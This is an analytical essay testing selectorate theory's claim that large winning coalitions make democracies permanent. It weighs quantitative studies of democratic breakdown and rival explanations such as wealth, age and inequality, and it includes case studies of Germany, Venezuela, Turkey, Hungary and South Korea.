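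The most favourable evidence for permanence is a note to the article saying that revolutions and coups "virtually never occur in the largest coalition systems". This fits the theory well, but countries reach the top of the index only when their election authorities and opposition parties are already free from government control, and those protections may be what deters plotters. The observation also leaves out takeovers by elected leaders, which these data don't count as coups or revolutions.

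Even if 30 democracies each spent 40 years above a proposed cut-point without a breakdown, that would not prove that democracies above it are safe from breakdown. By the usual 95 percent standard, those 1,200 country-years would still be compatible with a breakdown risk of 1 in 400 per year. Over a century, that risk would give each democracy a 22 percent chance of collapse.

### Tests against actual breakdowns

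A direct test would record W for every democracy each year and check whether the risk of breakdown falls to almost nothing above some value of W. A short search found no study that uses W this way to predict democratic breakdown. Some may exist, but the theory's best-known tests concern policy, leaders' survival, and changes in W itself.

The closest independent evidence uses a different measure of coalition size. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026) summarises research based on expert estimates of regime support that Knutsen and colleagues collected for 1789 to 2020. Regimes with larger support coalitions last significantly longer, both among autocracies alone and after accounting for economic development and the degree of democracy. This answers one of the main complaints about W, because the experts estimated coalition size directly and the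 effect remains after accounting for democracy.

A larger coalition lowers the risk that a popular uprising will end the regime, but Kiflemariam and Knutsen report no such reduction for military coups or for self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power. They state in their main points that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups, but their comparison by type of breakdown doesn't show this.

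These findings only partly support the permanence claim. Selectorate theorists expect outsiders in a large-coalition regime to be fairly content, which agrees with the finding on uprisings. They also expect supporters to stop a leader who tries to shrink the coalition, so a larger coalition should protect against self-coups. But coalition size seems to help least against this kind of threat, and Kelemen and Knutsen (2026) add that most democracies that have broken down in recent years fell to members of their own government rather than to coups from outside it.

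Self-coups are rare, so an analysis could easily miss a real effect. Knutsen and colleagues define a regime by its rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, so the breakdowns they count include dictatorships that gave way to democracy. They also measure support for the regime. A fair test of the theory would need to measure the leader's own coalition instead, and look separately at the democracies where that coalition was largest.

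The same research found that the diversity of a coalition matters as well as its size. For an otherwise average regime, the predicted risk of breakdown within a year falls from about 10 percent with one supporting social group to less than 4 percent with ten or more. If those risks stayed constant, the regime with one group would have a 65 percent chance of breaking down within ten years, and the regime with ten or more would have a chance of less than 34 percent. Kiflemariam and Knutsen reason that groups with different resources, such as money, weapons or organisation, can help a regime survive different kinds of trouble. The basic selectorate model does not include this effect. Leaders in the model prefer some supporters to others, but every supporter carries equal weight, so the mix of social groups does not affect a coalition's strength.

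Another test of the theory is what happens to leaders who weaken democracy. If the members of a large coalition defend it, such leaders should lose office. In *Reconciling Selectorate Theory with Democratic Erosion*, a master's thesis, Sharman (2020) argues that too many have survived for this to be true. Sharman counts 43 of 67 wealthy democracies where V-Dem's electoral democracy score fell in 2017, compared with 6 of 11 in 1950. The share rose only from 55 to 64 percent, and many of the falls were tiny. But the share of wealthy democracies with larger declines also reached its highest level in the decade before the thesis.

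Sharman blames polarisation, the division of voters into hostile camps. Some voters approve of damage to democracy because it keeps the other camp out of power, and others disapprove but are unwilling to vote for another party. Sharman tested this explanation using data on how long leaders and parties stayed in office and found some support for it. In the selectorate model, by contrast, members of the coalition care only about the goods they receive, so a leader who threatens their places has no other way to keep their support. Where voters fear the opposition more than they fear losing influence over their own leader, a large coalition may not remove her even when it has the numbers to do so.

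## Does wealth or age explain democratic survival better than coalition size?

Regimes with the largest coalitions are mostly rich democracies, and many of them are old. They may last because of their wealth or age, and a large coalition may just be something stable democracies have in common. The evidence that wealth protects democracies is strong enough that selectorate theorists want to explain the effect with their own theory.

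### The Argentine threshold

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) followed 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and recorded when their democracies fell. It measured income per person in the previous year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, and left out six countries that earned at least half of their income from oil.

| Income per person | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Risk per year |
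|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, which had a per capita income of $6,055 in 1975, the year before a coup. 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income, and none collapsed. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

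Przeworski and Limongi set their threshold at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, so there could be no breakdowns above it. How long democracies survived above it is more informative. They lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown. If they had faced the same risk as democracies with incomes between $4,001 and $6,000, about ten would have collapsed, so luck is a poor explanation for their survival. Even so, by the usual 95 percent standard, this record is compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 250 per year.

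Rich democracies also survived years without income growth better than poor ones did. Democracies with incomes up to $2,000 went through a combined 107 years in which income did not grow, and 12 democracies fell the year after. Democracies with incomes above $7,000 also went through 107 such years, and none fell.

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that dictatorship is less attractive in a rich country. Political rivals can accept election results and each receive part of the national income, or fight for a dictatorship in which the winner takes all of it. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, and a rich economy takes longer to recover from a fight. Richer countries also have better-educated citizens, but when Przeworski and Limongi controlled for years of schooling, income still had a much stronger effect.

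Wealth did not turn dictatorships into democracies as reliably as it sustained existing democracies. Singapore was still a dictatorship in 1990 with a per capita income of $11,698, and East Germany had reached $10,433 in 1988, the year before the Berlin Wall fell. Przeworski and Limongi conclude that democracies appear at many levels of income but survive in rich countries, so rich democracies accumulate over time. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development and the International System*, partly disagrees, arguing that development encourages transitions to democracy as well as stabilising it. Some economists doubt that income has either effect, because the link between income and democracy disappears when they compare each country with its own past.

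Later cases are a harder test of the threshold. According to Ulfelder's *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* (2010), the 2006 coup made Thailand one of the richest countries ever to lose its democracy. Hungary is a clearer challenge, because its income per person in Przeworski and Limongi's data had already reached $5,650 in 1987, under communism. Another 7 percent of growth would have taken it past Argentina, and it was well above that level by 2018, when V-Dem first classified it as an autocracy. Mexico had reached $6,463 by 1981, under one-party rule, and V-Dem now narrowly classifies it as an autocracy too.

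If V-Dem is right about either country, the threshold no longer holds. But the two countries may not count as exceptions if a democracy breaks down only when its government can no longer lose an election. Democracy declined in both under elected leaders, whereas soldiers ended Argentine democracy in 1976, so a rule derived from a period when coups were common may not apply to takeovers by elected leaders.

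Argentina was an unusual place to find the limit. It accounts for both breakdowns above $5,000 and one of the two between $4,001 and $5,000. *Level of Development and Democracy* finds that Latin American democracies sometimes survived at low incomes and failed at moderately high ones between 1945 and 1996. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) re-examined a later study of 20 Latin American countries and found that income did protect democracy once he left out Argentina and Uruguay. Before each of the five breakdowns in those two countries, the armed forces had radical aims and preferred dictatorship. A selectorate theorist could say that Argentine presidents needed the support of the army as well as voters, but an index of coalition size based on elections and parties wouldn't show this.

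### Does a democracy become safer with age?

Old democracies break down less often than young ones, but this may be because fragile democracies fail early and sturdier ones survive. The difference therefore doesn't show that any given democracy becomes safer as it ages.

Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, built a statistical model to separate these possibilities. It divides surviving democracies into those that have consolidated, and so face no real risk of a return to dictatorship, and those that have merely been fortunate so far. Nobody can observe directly which kind a country is, so the model estimates the probability from the country's characteristics and from how long democracies like it have lasted. If a proportion c of new democracies are consolidated, the proportion still alive after t years is

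c + (1 − c) × (chance that an unconsolidated democracy lasts t years)

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all new democracies are consolidated and the rest face a 5 percent risk of breaking down each year. The average risk starts at 2.5 percent. After 20 years, only 36 percent of the fragile democracies are left, so 74 percent of the survivors are consolidated and the average risk is 1.3 percent. After 40 years the average is 0.6 percent, about three-quarters lower than at the start, although no country has become safer.

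Svolik found that a country's level of development, its type of executive (presidential or parliamentary) and the kind of dictatorship that preceded its democracy predict whether that democracy consolidates. Recessions predict when an unconsolidated democracy will fall, but those three factors don't. A rich country's democracy is therefore probably safe in a recession because it has already consolidated, while a recession may bring down a democracy that hasn't.

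Age is therefore less of a rival explanation to coalition size than it first seems. In the selectorate model, a regime's age makes no difference once the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate are fixed. But if large coalitions make democracy permanent, researchers would still find that old democracies are safe, because democracies with large coalitions would survive to old age. Svolik's approach suggests a better test, which is to control for income, executive type and past dictatorship and see whether coalition size predicts which democracies consolidate.

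Age could also protect democracy directly if citizens gradually come to value and defend it. The evidence is mixed. Treisman reanalysed another researcher's estimates of public support for democracy, drawn from surveys in many countries between 1988 and 2017. In electoral democracies, the quality of democracy tended to fall where support fell, but Treisman found no such connection in liberal democracies, which are mostly older. In Hungary, Poland, Spain and the United States, support tended to be higher when the quality of democracy was lower. This may be because people value democracy more when they see it threatened, which would hide any protection that public support provides.

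Thailand's coup is hard to explain by age as well as by wealth. Ulfelder points out that the country's democracy had lasted 15 years and had passed power peacefully between parties, and that the economy had grown solidly for several years under the prime minister whom the army removed. He argues that coups can happen even when everyone involved would prefer democracy to survive, because politicians and officers don't know what their rivals intend, and some seize power for fear that others will do it first and shut them out. Selectorate theorists expect the fear of exclusion to make supporters defend a large coalition, but in Ulfelder's account this fear can lead them to attack it.

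### A risk of one in 3,000

Treisman estimated the risk of democratic breakdown from income, growth, democratic experience, past breakdowns, the type of executive and conditions abroad. He used several measures of democracy, some with records going back to the nineteenth century. In the estimates based on Polity, doubling a country's income lowers its risk by about 35 percent, and each extra percentage point of growth lowers it by about 8 percent. Longer experience of democracy also lowers the risk. Wealth and experience go with a lower risk of both coups and takeovers by elected leaders, which is evidence against the view that wealth protects only against coups.

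These estimates compare countries with the same initial democracy score. The older index of coalition size (W) draws on the same Polity data, so the estimates are some evidence that wealth doesn't protect democracies merely because rich countries have large coalitions. Among countries with the same income, those with higher initial scores have a lower risk of ceasing to be democracies. That would fit selectorate theory, but a country that starts further above the cutoff for democracy also needs a larger drop in its score to fall below it.

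Income's effect is statistically insignificant for every measure of democracy when Treisman adds state capacity, oil revenue and inequality, which are available for fewer countries and years. State capacity, meaning a government's ability to administer the country, lowers the risk significantly in two of the five versions. Rich democracies may last because they have competent governments, but capacity and income are so closely correlated (0.86) that the data can hardly separate their effects.

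In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Treisman estimated that the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. No democracy had ever failed when its estimated risk was that low. The same model gives a risk 78 times as high for Germany in 1932 and 203 times as high for Chile in 1972, each the year before democracy collapsed. Those multiples imply risks of less than 3 percent for Germany and less than 7 percent for Chile. So although the model can identify the kinds of country in which democracies fail, it is of little use for predicting when a particular democracy will fail.

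Treisman (2023) concludes in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that low incomes and young institutions explain recent backsliding well, because so many countries became democracies in the late twentieth century while they were still poor. He did not include the size of the leader's coalition, so his results can't show whether coalition size would have explained the same cases.

Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao are similarly confident about affluent democracies. In *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), they accept that today's demagogues resemble those of the 1920s and 1930s, but warn that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because they were exceptional. Income is another reason to be careful with the comparison. By Przeworski and Limongi's rough guesses, the European democracies that fell between the wars had incomes of $1,474 (Germany) to $1,974 (Finland), a quarter to a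 third of Argentina's in 1975.

*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), in the same journal, draws the opposite lesson from history, arguing that older theories of democratic stability would have pointed to the risk of backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. The two positions are compatible if one concerns collapse and the other decline. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Stanford's summary of a talk by Treisman, makes this distinction for the United States, describing the odds of breakdown as extremely low but erosion in the quality of democracy as plausible. V-Dem no longer classifies the country as a liberal democracy, which is evidence of erosion and doesn't refute the low estimate for breakdown.

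A harder objection is that the past may be a poor guide, because elected leaders have only recently become the main threat to rich democracies. There are therefore few examples of how rich democracies cope with such leaders. Treisman accepts that the pattern could change and offers his figures as a baseline.

### Can the welfare curve explain why rich democracies last?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the welfare curve to explain Przeworski and Limongi's finding, but wealth alone doesn't move a country along that curve. In the worked case, doubling government revenue raises members' welfare by the same proportion at every coalition size, so a purge is exactly as attractive as it was before. The curve's turning point doesn't change, and neither does the chance of success that coup plotters need.

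The explanation therefore needs a link between wealth and coalition size. Selectorate theorists can argue that leaders with large coalitions provide public goods, which make the country rich, so that wealth and stability have the same cause. The doubtful step is the effect on growth, which was among the results that weakened when Clarke and Stone corrected the statistics. Countries can also become rich without a large coalition, as Singapore did.

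The price of public goods might provide another link. If a competent administration can supply them at half the price, the turning point in the worked case drops from 154 supporters to 87, which puts a coalition of 100 above it instead of below. This would fit Treisman's results for state capacity. But public goods may also become more expensive as wages rise, and nobody has measured their price across countries in the way the model requires.

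The timing of breakdowns fits selectorate theory less well. In countries with incomes up to $2,000, the yearly risk of breakdown was about 11 percent after a year without growth and 5 percent after a year of growth. A recession endangers the leader without changing the number of supporters the constitution requires. Selectorate theorists expect endangered leaders to change institutions, but only where coalitions are not already large. To explain these breakdowns, they would have to show that the poor democracies that fell had mid-sized coalitions beforehand.

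### Inequality and the threat of revolution

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as the result of a conflict over money between a rich elite and a poorer majority. When the poor could mount a revolution, the elite wants to buy them off by promising redistribution. But the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep the promise once the threat of revolution has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it gives the poor the power to set taxes.

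The same conflict can later destroy democracy. A coup lets the elite escape redistribution, so it is more tempting where incomes are very unequal and voters want more redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that radical reform such as land redistribution reduces the future incentive for a coup but may provoke one while the reform is under way. They cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

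Selectorate theory implies that two democracies with the same coalition size and selectorate are equally likely to survive, even if incomes are more unequal in one of them. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the more unequal one to be in greater danger. They also expect the threat to come from rich people who lose under democracy, whereas selectorate theorists mainly fear the leader and her favourites, who gain from a smaller coalition. Chile in 1973 is easier to explain with Acemoglu and Robinson's account, because the coup removed the leader, while Hungary is easier to explain with selectorate theory, because the elected leader himself did the damage.

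The general evidence that inequality makes democracies more likely to break down is weak. Treisman found no significant relationship between income inequality before tax and breakdown, and in four of his five versions of the analysis, more unequal democracies were, if anything, slightly safer. Aleman and Yang found that demands for redistribution are not enough to explain political transitions, and that economic development is by far the best guarantee of a democracy's resilience. These results count against a simple link between inequality and coups. They are less decisive against the whole theory, because elected governments that fear a coup may hold back from taxing the rich, which would let democracy survive despite high inequality.

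### When one group outweighs the rest

In *Inequality, Development, and the Stability of Democracy* (2011), economists Florian Jung and Uwe Sunde set out a theory in which even a coalition of the entire population can break up. Society has three groups. Members of one have intellectual ability, members of another have physical strength, and the rest have only their working time. A group's power equals its total income, and any group or alliance can seize the income of weaker opponents.

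No group can make a binding promise to its allies. If two groups combine to rob the third, the stronger partner can then rob the weaker one. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so no alliance of two can last. If one group earns more than half of all income, it therefore rules alone. Otherwise, all three rule together, which Jung and Sunde call democracy.

Technology can move a country from one outcome to the other. The example below applies their formulas to invented numbers. Half of all income comes from working time, and the other half comes from ability and strength, which start out equally productive.

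| Group | Share of population | Share of income at first | Share after ability becomes five times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| Strength | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Working time only | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome | | Democracy | Rule by the able minority |

In this example, democracy ends even though total income rises by 73 percent. It would have ended as soon as ability became about 2.3 times as productive as strength. Growth that favoured all three groups equally would have left democracy intact.

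Selectorate theory gives every supporter equal weight, so it predicts that a shift in who produces the country's income wouldn't matter if the leader still needed the same number of people. In Jung and Sunde's model, however, coalition size doesn't protect democracy once one group becomes stronger than the others combined. They reject the assumption, common in earlier models, that a country that becomes democratic stays democratic.

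The two theories also differ on majority rule. If the dominant group contains most of the population, Jung and Sunde call its rule a mass dictatorship, because it can take what it likes from everyone else. A selectorate theorist would expect good policy and stability, because the leader depends on more than half the population. Part of this disagreement is about the definition of democracy, since in an earlier version of the model, in *Lipset Reconsidered* (2010), Jung and Sunde counted any ruling coalition that represented a majority as a democracy.

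Jung and Sunde illustrate the model with Germany. In 1871, when about half of the workforce was in agriculture, a landed elite was strong enough to dominate the new empire. By 1919, industry had outgrown farming and incomes were more equal. However, they place the Weimar Republic near the border between democracy and rule by one group, where small changes could end democracy. After 1945, the landed elite had lost most of its estates and inequality was low. Average income was lower than after the First World War, yet West German democracy lasted, which is evidence that a country need not be rich before democracy can last.

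The German case is weak evidence for Jung and Sunde's own mechanism, however. They had no direct measurements of the three groups' power and inferred Germany's position partly from the regimes they wanted to explain. They left out East Germany because of Soviet control, but West Germany's constitution also needed approval from its occupiers, Britain, France and the United States. West Germany also grew rich quickly, so it was poor only in its first years as a democracy.

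### Poor democracies with large coalitions

The explanations are hardest to separate in countries such as Sweden, where wealth, age and a large coalition all predict survival. They predict different outcomes for poor democracies with large coalitions and for rich democracies with mid-sized ones.

| Explanation | Poor democracy, large coalition | Rich democracy, mid-sized coalition |
|---|---|---|
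| Selectorate theory | Lasts | Unstable |
| Wealth | At risk | Lasts |
| Age | Lasts if old | Lasts if old |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | At risk if very unequal | At risk if very unequal |
| Jung and Sunde | Lasts unless one group outweighs the rest | Lasts unless one group outweighs the rest |

India is the best-known case in the left-hand column. For its first decades as a republic, it belonged in the poorest of Przeworski and Limongi's income groups, where a democracy at average risk had less than a 4 percent chance of lasting 25 years. India's lasted from 1950 until Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, and voters removed her in 1977. That record favours coalition size over wealth as an explanation. But V-Dem has classified India as an autocracy in recent years, after decades of economic growth, which is a problem for both explanations. It is also uncertain how large an Indian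 leader's coalition was, because local patrons delivered blocs of votes.

Botswana was very poor at independence in 1966 and has held regular elections ever since. The same party won every election until 2024, so for nearly 60 years nobody could observe whether the government would accept defeat. It left office when it lost, but by then diamonds had made Botswana a middle-income country, so only its first decades are evidence about whether a large coalition can protect a poor democracy.

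Rich democracies with mid-sized coalitions are even rarer, and the nearest examples may not be democracies. Singapore is rich and holds elections, but the same party has won them all since 1959, so an index based on parties and election authorities would probably place it towards the middle. Its institutions have changed little, although the theorists find that mid-sized coalitions are the least stable. Malaysia fits that finding better, since its long-ruling alliance of parties lost power in an election in 2018.

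A fairly small study of poor democracies could settle the question, though a handful of countries can't. Suppose researchers identified 20 democracies with large coalitions and incomes between $1,001 and $2,000 in Przeworski and Limongi's dollars, and followed each for 15 years. About 12 of the 20 would collapse if income determined the risk, but almost none would if a large coalition made democracy permanent. The researchers would have to estimate each coalition's size at the start from electoral rules and the influence of patrons and soldiers, not from how well the country's democracy was working. They would also have to count both coups and takeovers by elected leaders as collapses, and compare the 20 with equally poor and equally old democracies whose leaders needed fewer supporters.

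## How have elected leaders narrowed the coalition they depend on?

Selectorate theory is weakest at explaining leaders who won office from a mass electorate and then reduced the number of people whose support they needed. In Germany, Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary, such leaders did this over months or years, while millions of voters kept supporting a leader or party that was making their support less necessary. A South Korean president failed when he tried to do it in one night.

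### Germany, 1930–33

A chancellor in the Weimar Republic normally needed a majority in the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. The last government with a reliable majority fell in March 1930. President Paul von Hindenburg then appointed chancellors who ruled through his emergency decrees. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg signed about 60 decrees. That September the Reichstag voted against Chancellor Franz von Papen by 512 to 42, but he stayed in office for another two months. By then a chancellor's essential supporters were Hindenburg, his advisers and the army's leaders.

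The Nazi vote rose from 18.3 percent in September 1930 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, then fell to 33.1 percent in November. Adolf Hitler lost the April 1932 presidential election to Hindenburg, by 37 percent to 53. He became chancellor on 30 January 1933 because Papen and other conservatives persuaded Hindenburg that they could control Hitler.

A decree of 28 February 1933 suspended civil liberties. On 5 March the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote, and their nationalist allies won another 8 percent. On 23 March the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The Nazis and nationalists had only 340 seats, so about a hundred of the votes in favour came from the Catholic Centre Party and smaller parties. Storm troopers had surrounded the building, and the police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding.

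The Centre Party gave up its bargaining power in return for Hitler's assurances about the churches and the constitution. By July 1933 it had dissolved itself. Jung and Sunde stress that nobody can enforce a political bargain when democracy itself is at stake, and the Centre's deal is a clear example. In June 1934 Hitler had the leaders of the storm troopers murdered, although they had helped him take power. This is an extreme case of the selectorate model's prediction that a new ruler will drop some of the people who helped him into office.

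The German case supports the theorists' defence that failed democracies had small coalitions, since the chancellor's coalition was clearly small before Hitler took office. But the defence does not explain why the coalition shrank between 1930 and 1932. The Social Democrats, the largest party in the Reichstag until July 1932, could have helped to bring down the first of the governments that ruled by decree. They tolerated it because they feared another election would strengthen the Nazis.

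### Venezuela from 1999

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. His opponents controlled Congress, so he asked voters to approve electing an assembly to write a new constitution. His allies won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats with a much smaller share of the vote. The new constitution, which voters approved in December 1999, abolished the Senate, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed him to run for immediate re-election.

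Chávez then replaced people who could have obstructed him. After a failed coup in 2002 and a long strike, he dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. In 2004 his allies in parliament enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. He won 63 percent of the vote in 2006. In 2007 he narrowly lost a referendum that would have ended presidential term limits, but he won another on the same question in 2009 with 55 percent.

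All this time Chávez still needed about half of the voters, but under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the essential supporters eventually became officers, judges and election officials instead. When the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in December 2015, the Supreme Court blocked its laws, and in 2017 Maduro set up a rival assembly. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared him re-elected without publishing results for each polling station, although the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed that he had lost heavily.

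Ulfelder counts Venezuela in the 2000s among the "creeping coups", which are hard to see partly because the leaders who carry them out have reason to hide them. He also notes that such leaders increasingly manipulate registration, district boundaries or the media instead of tampering with ballots. Venezuelan voters who approved the early changes were not obviously acting against their interests, since Chávez was still competing for their votes and spending oil money on them. They lost their influence years later, under his successor, Nicolás Maduro.

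### Turkey from 2007

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) came to power in 2002 with 34 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, because parties that won less than 10 percent of the vote got no seats. But to govern, Erdoğan also needed at least the tolerance of generals and judges, few of whom had probably voted for him. In April 2007 the general staff threatened to intervene over the AKP's candidate for president. The party called an early election and raised its vote to 47 percent. In 2008, six of the eleven judges on the Constitutional Court voted to close the party, one fewer than the law required.

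He removed that need in stages. In October 2007, voters approved direct presidential elections. In September 2010, 58 percent of voters backed changes that enlarged the Constitutional Court to 17 members and the council that appoints judges from 7 to 22. Many liberals voted for the changes because they expected them to weaken the army's influence over politics. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In April 2017, under a state of emergency, 51 percent of voters chose to abolish the post of prime minister and give most of its powers to the president.

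This last change enlarged the winning coalition from roughly a quarter of the voters to half, by the theorists' own method of counting. Erdoğan has had to rely on the votes of a small nationalist party since 2018. Yet he now has much less to fear from judges, military officers and newspaper owners than he did in 2007. A single figure for coalition size cannot record both the rise in the number of voters he needs and the fall in the number of people who can restrain him.

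A leader who still depends on voters can protect himself by limiting whom they can vote for. In Turkey, Yeung (2025) notes in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, voters punished the AKP in Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election but did not remove Erdoğan when they later had the chance. He won the 2023 run-off with 52 percent. In March 2025, police arrested the winner of the Istanbul election, Ekrem İmamoğlu, just as his party was about to nominate him for president.

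### Hungary from 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. A two-thirds majority there can change the constitution without a referendum, so one election gave Orbán the power to change any law, including the constitution.

By the end of 2010, Fidesz had taken away the opposition's say in choosing constitutional judges and stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most budget laws. It adopted a new constitution in 2011. That December, a new election law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, raised the share of seats filled by single-member districts from 46 to 53 percent, and abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could have united behind one candidate.

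In the selectorate model, a leader falls if one member of the winning coalition defects. In Hungary's 2014 election, Fidesz lost some 440,000 votes, about a sixth of its total, and its share of the vote fell to 45 percent. Under the rules it had written, it still kept two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution.

Orbán also appointed people who would keep their posts if he lost an election. Antena 3's *Peter Magyar schimbă constituția Ungariei* describes Fidesz loyalists throughout the state, the media and the courts, and on the boards of foundations that controlled nearly two dozen universities and think tanks. These people gained from a smaller coalition, much like the favourites in the worked case. Ordinary Fidesz voters gained little from it, but their party was in power, and the changes to courts and electoral districts harmed them in no way they would notice.

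Orbán nevertheless lost the April 2026 election, in which Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats under the electoral system that had favored Fidesz. V-Dem had classified Hungary as an autocracy, but the government could still lose an election, so Orbán's winning coalition had shrunk less than the damage to Hungary's institutions suggested. Magyar had held state posts under Fidesz before breaking with it in 2024, and he resembles the challenger in the model, who must win over at least one of the leader's supporters. But Hungary's economy was stagnant and its public services were failing, so it is doubtful that Fidesz voters left because they feared for their places in the coalition.

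### A two-thirds majority changes hands

Magyar's government soon used its power to change the constitution. In June, parliament voted to bar anyone who has served eight years as prime minister since May 1990 from holding the post again, according to Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier*. Orbán had served for 20 years. Fidesz called the rule retroactive and aimed at one man, while Tisza answered that it would apply to Magyar too.

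A larger constitutional amendment followed on 13 July. It ends President Tamás Sulyok's term early, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute. Tisza won the vote 139 to 6 while Fidesz boycotted it, iDNES.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta* reported. The amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years in office, which would keep several leading Fidesz politicians from standing again. It gives the Constitutional Court back the power to review budget laws and restores a retirement age of 70 for its judges, which would force out four of the 15.

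Human Rights Watch compared the amendment to the methods of the Fidesz era, according to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*. András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court whose term Fidesz cut short in 2011, defended the amendment, provided it leads to a new constitutional order. He said a country under the rule of law could not use such measures, but that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state.

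In selectorate terms, Magyar is removing the previous leader's supporters, as any new leader would. His other plans are harder for the theory to explain. In July Tisza proposed a more proportional electoral system to prevent any one party from winning a constitutional majority (HNonline.sk, *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, 2026). In the theory, leaders always prefer to depend on fewer people, but this reform would make Magyar depend on more. He may expect to be in opposition one day, or he may need to keep his promises to voters who had just watched one party rewrite the rules. Until the reform becomes law, it is only weak evidence against the theory. The term limit is not secure either, because another government with two-thirds of the seats could repeal it.

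### Seoul, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's presidency in 2022 with 48.6 percent of the vote. Two years later, opposition parties won 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. On 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law, banned all political activity and sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission. If he had succeeded, he would have depended on his defence minister and a few commanders.

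Within three hours, 190 members of the Assembly got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. Crowds blocked the soldiers, many of whom carried out their orders slowly, and Yoon backed down before dawn.

Ending martial law took 151 votes, so the 172 members from other parties could have done it alone. But impeaching Yoon took 200 votes, and the opposition had only 192. At the first attempt, on 7 December, all but three of his party's 108 members stayed away and the motion failed. A week later, after large protests, a second motion passed by 204 to 85, with at least 12 members of his party in favour. The Constitutional Court confirmed his removal in April 2025.

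Yoon's opponents therefore stopped the takeover, and a small group of his supporters then made it possible to punish him. Only eight of his party's 108 legislators had to defect, which fits the theory's claim that a leader with a large coalition can fall when a few supporters leave. But most of the party's legislators stood by him even after he had sent soldiers into the Assembly. If his party had held a majority, as Orbán's did, ending martial law would have required many more of them to turn against him.

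### Would voters punish their own party?

Supporters may stay loyal because they are willing to lose influence to keep their rivals out of power. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether American voters make this trade. In August and September 2018, they gave 1,691 people 16 choices, each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or telling the governor to ignore unfavourable court rulings.

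Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50.0 to 38.3 percent. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate if both candidates respected democracy, and 54.8 percent did so if only their own party's candidate did not, a loss of about 13 percent of the candidate's usual supporters. When the candidates had the combinations of party and policy found in real elections, the undemocratic candidate lost only 3.5 percentage points. Most respondents had correctly identified these practices as undemocratic in an earlier survey, so ignorance does not explain why the loss was small.

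Graham and Svolik explain the result with a model in which a voter's payoff from a candidate is

payoff = −a × (distance between voter and candidate)² − d × M

Here a is the importance of policy, d is the importance of democracy, and M is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for any other. If only one candidate is undemocratic, the voter who is undecided between them moves away from the midpoint towards that candidate by

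shift = d / (2a × distance between the candidates)

With Graham and Svolik's illustrative values (a = 8, d = 2, candidates at 0.2 and −0.2), the shift is 0.31. If voters are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the undemocratic candidate's share falls from 50 to 34 percent. If the candidates stand twice as far apart, the share falls only to 42 percent, even though voters care about democracy as much as before.

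The same reasoning can be added to the selectorate model, which in its basic form leaves out fear of the other side. In the worked case, a member dropped from a coalition of 500 loses 19 percent of their welfare. A member who believes they would lose 25 percent under the other side will keep supporting the leader, even if they are sure the leader will drop them.

A real election gave similar results. In 2017, the Republican candidate for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives assaulted a journalist the day before the election. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. Voters crossed party lines to punish him only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50 percent to 44.

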